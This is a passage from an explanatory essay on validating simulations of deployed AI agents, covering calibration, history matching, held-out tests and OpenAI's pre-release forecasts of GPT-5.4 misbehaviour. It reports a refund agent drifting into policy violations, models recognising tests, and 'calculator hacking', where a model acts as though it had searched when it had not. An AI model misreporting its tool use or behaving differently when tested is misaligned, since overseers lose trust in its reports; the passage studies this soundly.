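A second mixture, of simulated players told to think a certain number of steps ahead, fitted the original game less well. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices was 0.3, compared with 0 for the fixed numbers. On two variants of the game, its divergence was 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for plain GPT-4o. Choosing between the two mixtures only by their fit to the original game would have favored the fixed-number mixture, even though it was useless.

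### Seventy-two chances to match

The refund laboratory's researchers decide how the simulated customers behave, how the agent's memory works, which clock and time map to use, which measures to compare, and on what date the deployment's record starts.

Formatting choices that look too trivial to report can change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the same strategic character in plain prose, in a bullet list or in a table. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. A researcher who reformats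 the descriptions of the refund shop's customers could therefore get a different drift curve without changing anything about the customers.

Choices made after the runs multiply quickly. Six measures, four clocks and three start dates give 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 comparisons. If a wrong set-up has a 5% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%

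The 72 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same agents and some of the measures overlap. If they always passed or failed together, the chance of at least one false pass would be only 5%. The true chance probably lies between that and the figure for independent comparisons. The average number of false passes is 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 however strongly the comparisons are correlated, but correlation makes the passes cluster. If the chance of at least one false pass were 40%, about what ten independent comparisons would give, a wrong set-up that passed any comparison would pass nine on average. Those nine might look like broad support even though they all came from one accident.

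Researchers could guard against this by testing each comparison at 5%/72, or about 0.07%, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5% however the comparisons are correlated. But with five shops and twenty laboratory runs, the interval around the final difference would then extend about 3.6 points on either side. That is wider than the 3-point margin, so even a laboratory that matched the shops perfectly would fail. With so few deployments, the researchers have to choose one main comparison before they see the data.

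### Settings and errors that trade places

In the simplest account of calibration, which Chkrebtii (2018) sets out in *Bayesian inference for computer experiments*, an observation is the simulator's output plus random error:

y(x) = m(x, θ) + ε(x)

Here x is the point at which someone takes the reading, such as a number of requests, and θ stands for the unknown settings. This assumes that some choice of θ makes the simulator exactly right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, drop that assumption by adding a discrepancy, δ, for what the simulator gets wrong even at its best settings:

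y(x) = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε(x)

*Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* applies much the same model to cases with few field observations, as is usual with deployed agents.

The difficulty is that the data reveal only the sum. Let θ be the number of points by which violations rise per 1,000 requests because grateful customers teach the agent to be lenient. Ignoring random error, the shop's readings of 4% after 1,300 requests and 13% after 5,200 fit all three of these settings:

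| θ | Simulator's two readings | Discrepancy needed | Estimate at 2,600 requests | Final rate if customers' thanks never reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% and 2% | +2 and +11 points | 7% | 13% |
| 1.54 | 4% and 10% | 0 and +3 points | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.6% and 12.4% | −0.6 and +0.6 points | 7% | 2.6% |

If the discrepancy changes steadily between the two readings, all three settings give an estimate of 7% at 2,600 requests, so the confusion does no harm when the goal is only to fill in the curve. But it matters to a shop deciding whether to hide customers' thanks from its agent, because hiding them could remove almost all of the drift or none of it. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) reports more generally that the method can give unreasonable values for the settings yet predict the real system more reliably.

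Leaving out the discrepancy makes the estimate of θ look more certain than it is. The best single value would then be about 2.1. Weekly readings would narrow the interval around that value, but it would still be wrong, because θ would be compensating for everything the simulator lacks, such as the effect of busier weeks.

If δ may take any shape, more readings from the same shop can't separate it from θ either, so the researchers need outside information. They might know that both agents start at 2%, which makes δ zero at the beginning, or they might limit the size of δ by studying other shops. Best of all, they could hide customers' thanks from one deployed agent and see what happens.

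### Keeping every plausible setting

History matching avoids choosing a single best setting. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of an underground reservoir until it reproduces past production. In the statistical version, researchers discard the settings that the data make implausible and keep all the others. They score each setting by

I(θ) = |y − m(θ)| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

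where V₁ is the variance of single deployments, including measurement error, V₂ is the variance allowed for discrepancy, and V₃ is the variance of the estimated laboratory mean. A common rule discards settings that score above 3, because for any distribution with a single peak at least 95% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

Suppose the refund researchers use standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.45 points. The denominator is then about 2.3, and the shop's final reading of 13% rules out every setting whose laboratory mean ends below about 6.2% or above 19.8%. An agent that never drifted scores 4.8, so it is ruled out. Most other settings remain, because one reading can decide little. The researchers can then forecast the next shop with all the remaining settings, and the spread of those forecasts shows how much uncertainty about the settings affects the prediction. If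 a second measure such as recall is available, a setting must pass on both.

The method can also discard every setting, which means the simulator can't reproduce the shop within the stated errors. A search for the best fit can't show this, because it always returns some setting. History matching can still be abused by making V₂, the allowance for discrepancy, so large that every setting counts as plausible. The researchers have to fix V₂ in advance, as they would an equivalence margin.

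### Simulated people and the evidence for them

A drift laboratory usually uses language models to play the customers, so doubts about simulated people apply to it. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people interacting in groups. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour was believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. One person classified the studies, so the exact counts may be a little off.

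Most of the studies ran their simulation only once. Nearly all used language models without further training, so calibration meant rewriting the prompt, usually to make the output look more natural. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation with 100 agents would cost about $5 with a cheap model at 2025 prices. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000.

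Defenders of the method accept many of these problems but think researchers can solve them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study it cites, simulations of 1,052 people, built from interviews, predicted their survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. The paper adds that most studies have used only a fraction of the available ways to improve accuracy. For now, it recommends simulated people for pilot and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. Larooij and Törnberg consider a similar use the most promising.

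Successes like these need to be compared with cases where no effect is expected. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 earlier experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence about whether people show the effect.

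Hullman and colleagues favour a method they call statistical calibration, which leaves the simulation's settings alone and corrects its results with real data. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the matched cases

For the refund agent, a matched case would be a shop together with a laboratory run that replays that shop's requests. The formula does not help with a single shop. If the laboratory average is 10%, the matched run also ends at 10%, and the shop ends at 13%, the correction is 3 points and the formula gives back the shop's 13%.

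Matching a laboratory run to each shop can help when there are several shops, provided the runs predict which shops drift most. If ρ is the correlation between a shop's final rate and that of its matched run, and both have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. With five shops, σ = 2 points and plenty of extra laboratory runs, matching lowers the standard error from 0.89 points to about 0.57 if ρ is 0.8, but raises it to 1.26 if ρ is zero.

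### Later sales from the same vending machines

Held-out data are deployment data that played no part in building, adjusting or choosing a simulation. *AutoVend*, the benchmark in which one agent runs 20 simulated vending machines, comes with a test of this kind for its customers. Its developers had six months of sales records from a real company. They estimated the demand model's data-based settings from the earlier records, then predicted weekly sales at 67 machines over the next eight weeks, averaging 100 simulations. They measured the error as

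Σ |actual − predicted| / Σ actual

with each sum taken over every machine and week. The simulator scored 0.473. Carrying forward each machine's average from the preceding four weeks scored 0.561, so the simulator reduced the error by about 16%. It also came within 0.7% of total sales, which means that its large errors on single machines mostly cancelled out.

The comparison slightly favours the simulator, because it received the actual shelf stock of the test weeks and the four-week average did not. The test also held prices at their usual level and the weather neutral. An agent in the benchmark sets its own prices, so its profits depend on how customers respond to price changes, which the test left out. The test also covers only how customers buy, which is one part of a drift laboratory, so a simulator could pass it and still make the agent drift at the wrong rate.

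### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has tested forecasts of how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. A newer, unreleased model then wrote the next response. Language-model judges counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, from harassment to lying about tool use. After the newer model's release, the same judges scored its real conversations.

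Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models noticing they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional evaluations.

The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a model release. The releases were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues made the predictions for the first two in hindsight. The correlation is also high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

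Williams and colleagues had named that assumption in advance as the baseline to beat. They scored each forecast rate p by how probable it made the result, using

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of offending responses out of N, and lower is better. The simulation beat the baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on the average score (p = 0.66). It did better where rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, winning 8 of 11, and worse elsewhere, winning 3 of 9. That is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants warning of large changes, although nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

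The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a much better guess. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any remaining gap had to come from the simulation's software and tools. Those differences accounted for most of the large errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A drift laboratory could run the same check by replaying the shop's actual requests to the shop's own model.

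The study's records also show how much late changes can matter. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The p-value against the baseline would have been 0.64 with the first forecasts and was 0.20 with the second. It rose to 0.66 after they corrected errors, including a baseline rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7. They published every stage, so readers can see that the lowest p-value depended partly on that copying error.

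These forecasts concern single responses, so they don't test whether a laboratory can reproduce months of accumulated change. In the same data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during those weeks.

### Why another deployment is a harder test

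The later weeks of a deployment share the agent, notes, customers and staff with the weeks that researchers used for tuning. If researchers hold out those later weeks as a test, a simulation tuned to one shop's peculiarities can still do well because the peculiarities are still there.

Suppose that shops' true violation rates differ from their common average by a standard deviation of 1.76 points, that each shop's difference lasts, and that error from the probes adds 0.95 points. One simulation predicts the common average correctly, while another has learned the first shop's rate exactly. Their typical errors are:

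| Simulation | Later weeks at the first shop | A different shop |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the common average | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Tuned to the first shop | 0.95 points | 2.7 points |

The tuned simulation's error at a different shop is √(1.76² + 1.76² + 0.95²), or about 2.66, because it includes the peculiarities of both the first shop and the new one. The tuned simulation would do better in a test on the first shop's later weeks, even though it is the worse choice for every other shop. That test is still the right one for an owner who only wants to forecast the first shop.

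Manning and Horton make the same point with a game in which people decide how much of $20 to give away. If most offers lie between $6 and $9, the instruction "choose a number between 6 and 9", fitted to a random half of the offers, will also predict the other half. But it fails if the sum is $5. They therefore tested their simulated players on different games. In the largest test, they drew 1,500 games at random from a population of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play them. The step-by-step players gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the model without instructions did. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole population of games, but not to games outside it.

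With five shops, the researchers can tune on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each shop has been the target. This gives them five whole-deployment errors, which are related because the tuning sets overlap. They should also leave the data from a sixth shop unused until the end and test on it only once. If they revise the simulation after seeing the result and test again, that shop becomes part of the tuning. A wrong set-up with a 5% chance of passing each test would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

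### Tests that the refund laboratory could fail

A locked analysis plan deals with the 72 comparisons. Before anyone opens the shop's records, the researchers deposit a dated document that names the main measure, the clock, the start date, the kind of time map and the margin. They should also specify what they will do if the shop changes its model halfway through. They can still run other comparisons afterwards if they label them as exploratory, and they can amend the plan if they record when and why.

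The plan should also name the simple forecasts that the laboratory has to beat. For the refund shop's reading of 13% at week 26, they would have done as follows:

| Forecast | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No drift from the starting rate | 2% | 11 points |
| Week-13 reading carried forward | 4% | 9 points |
| Straight line by weeks | 6% | 7 points |
| Straight line by requests | 10% | 3 points |
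| Laboratory mean | 10% | 3 points |

The laboratory easily beats the forecast of no drift. But a straight line through the starting rate and the week-13 reading, plotted against requests, does just as well without the laboratory. The laboratory would prove worth building only if it predicted something the line can't, such as the effect of a new memory system or the week-13 reading itself, which the line needs as an input.

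Researchers can test the whole procedure on deliberately wrong simulations to see whether it rejects any of them. They might build simulations in which the agent loses its notes every night or customers never react to a decision, and then tune each one as hard as the real candidate. If 12 of 20 wrong simulations pass, a pass by the real candidate multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, even if a correct simulation always passes. The researchers can also try to tune the real candidate to an invented deployment in which violations fall from 10% to 2%. If that works too, its fit to the shop is weak evidence that it is correct.

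Finally, the training data of the language models in the laboratory may include accounts of the deployment. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage and warn that a model may repeat published findings, which are then mistaken for results of the simulation. The risk is obvious for Project Vend because the press covered it widely. A recent model playing a customer might ask for metal cubes because the story was in its training data, and the simulation would seem to have reproduced a real craze.

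The safest remedy is to use a deployment that nobody had written about when the models' training data were collected. Manning and Horton consider it practically impossible to guarantee that test cases are separate from the training data of existing models, which is one reason they invented new games. Researchers who have to use a famous case can prompt the models for details of it, but a model that can't supply them may still be influenced by the case. A more informative check is to change the names, products and dates but keep the business the same. If the craze for metal cubes disappears when the shop sells garden tools, the original match probably came partly from the training data. The risk is smaller for a private refund shop, unless the model's supplier trains on the shop's conversations.
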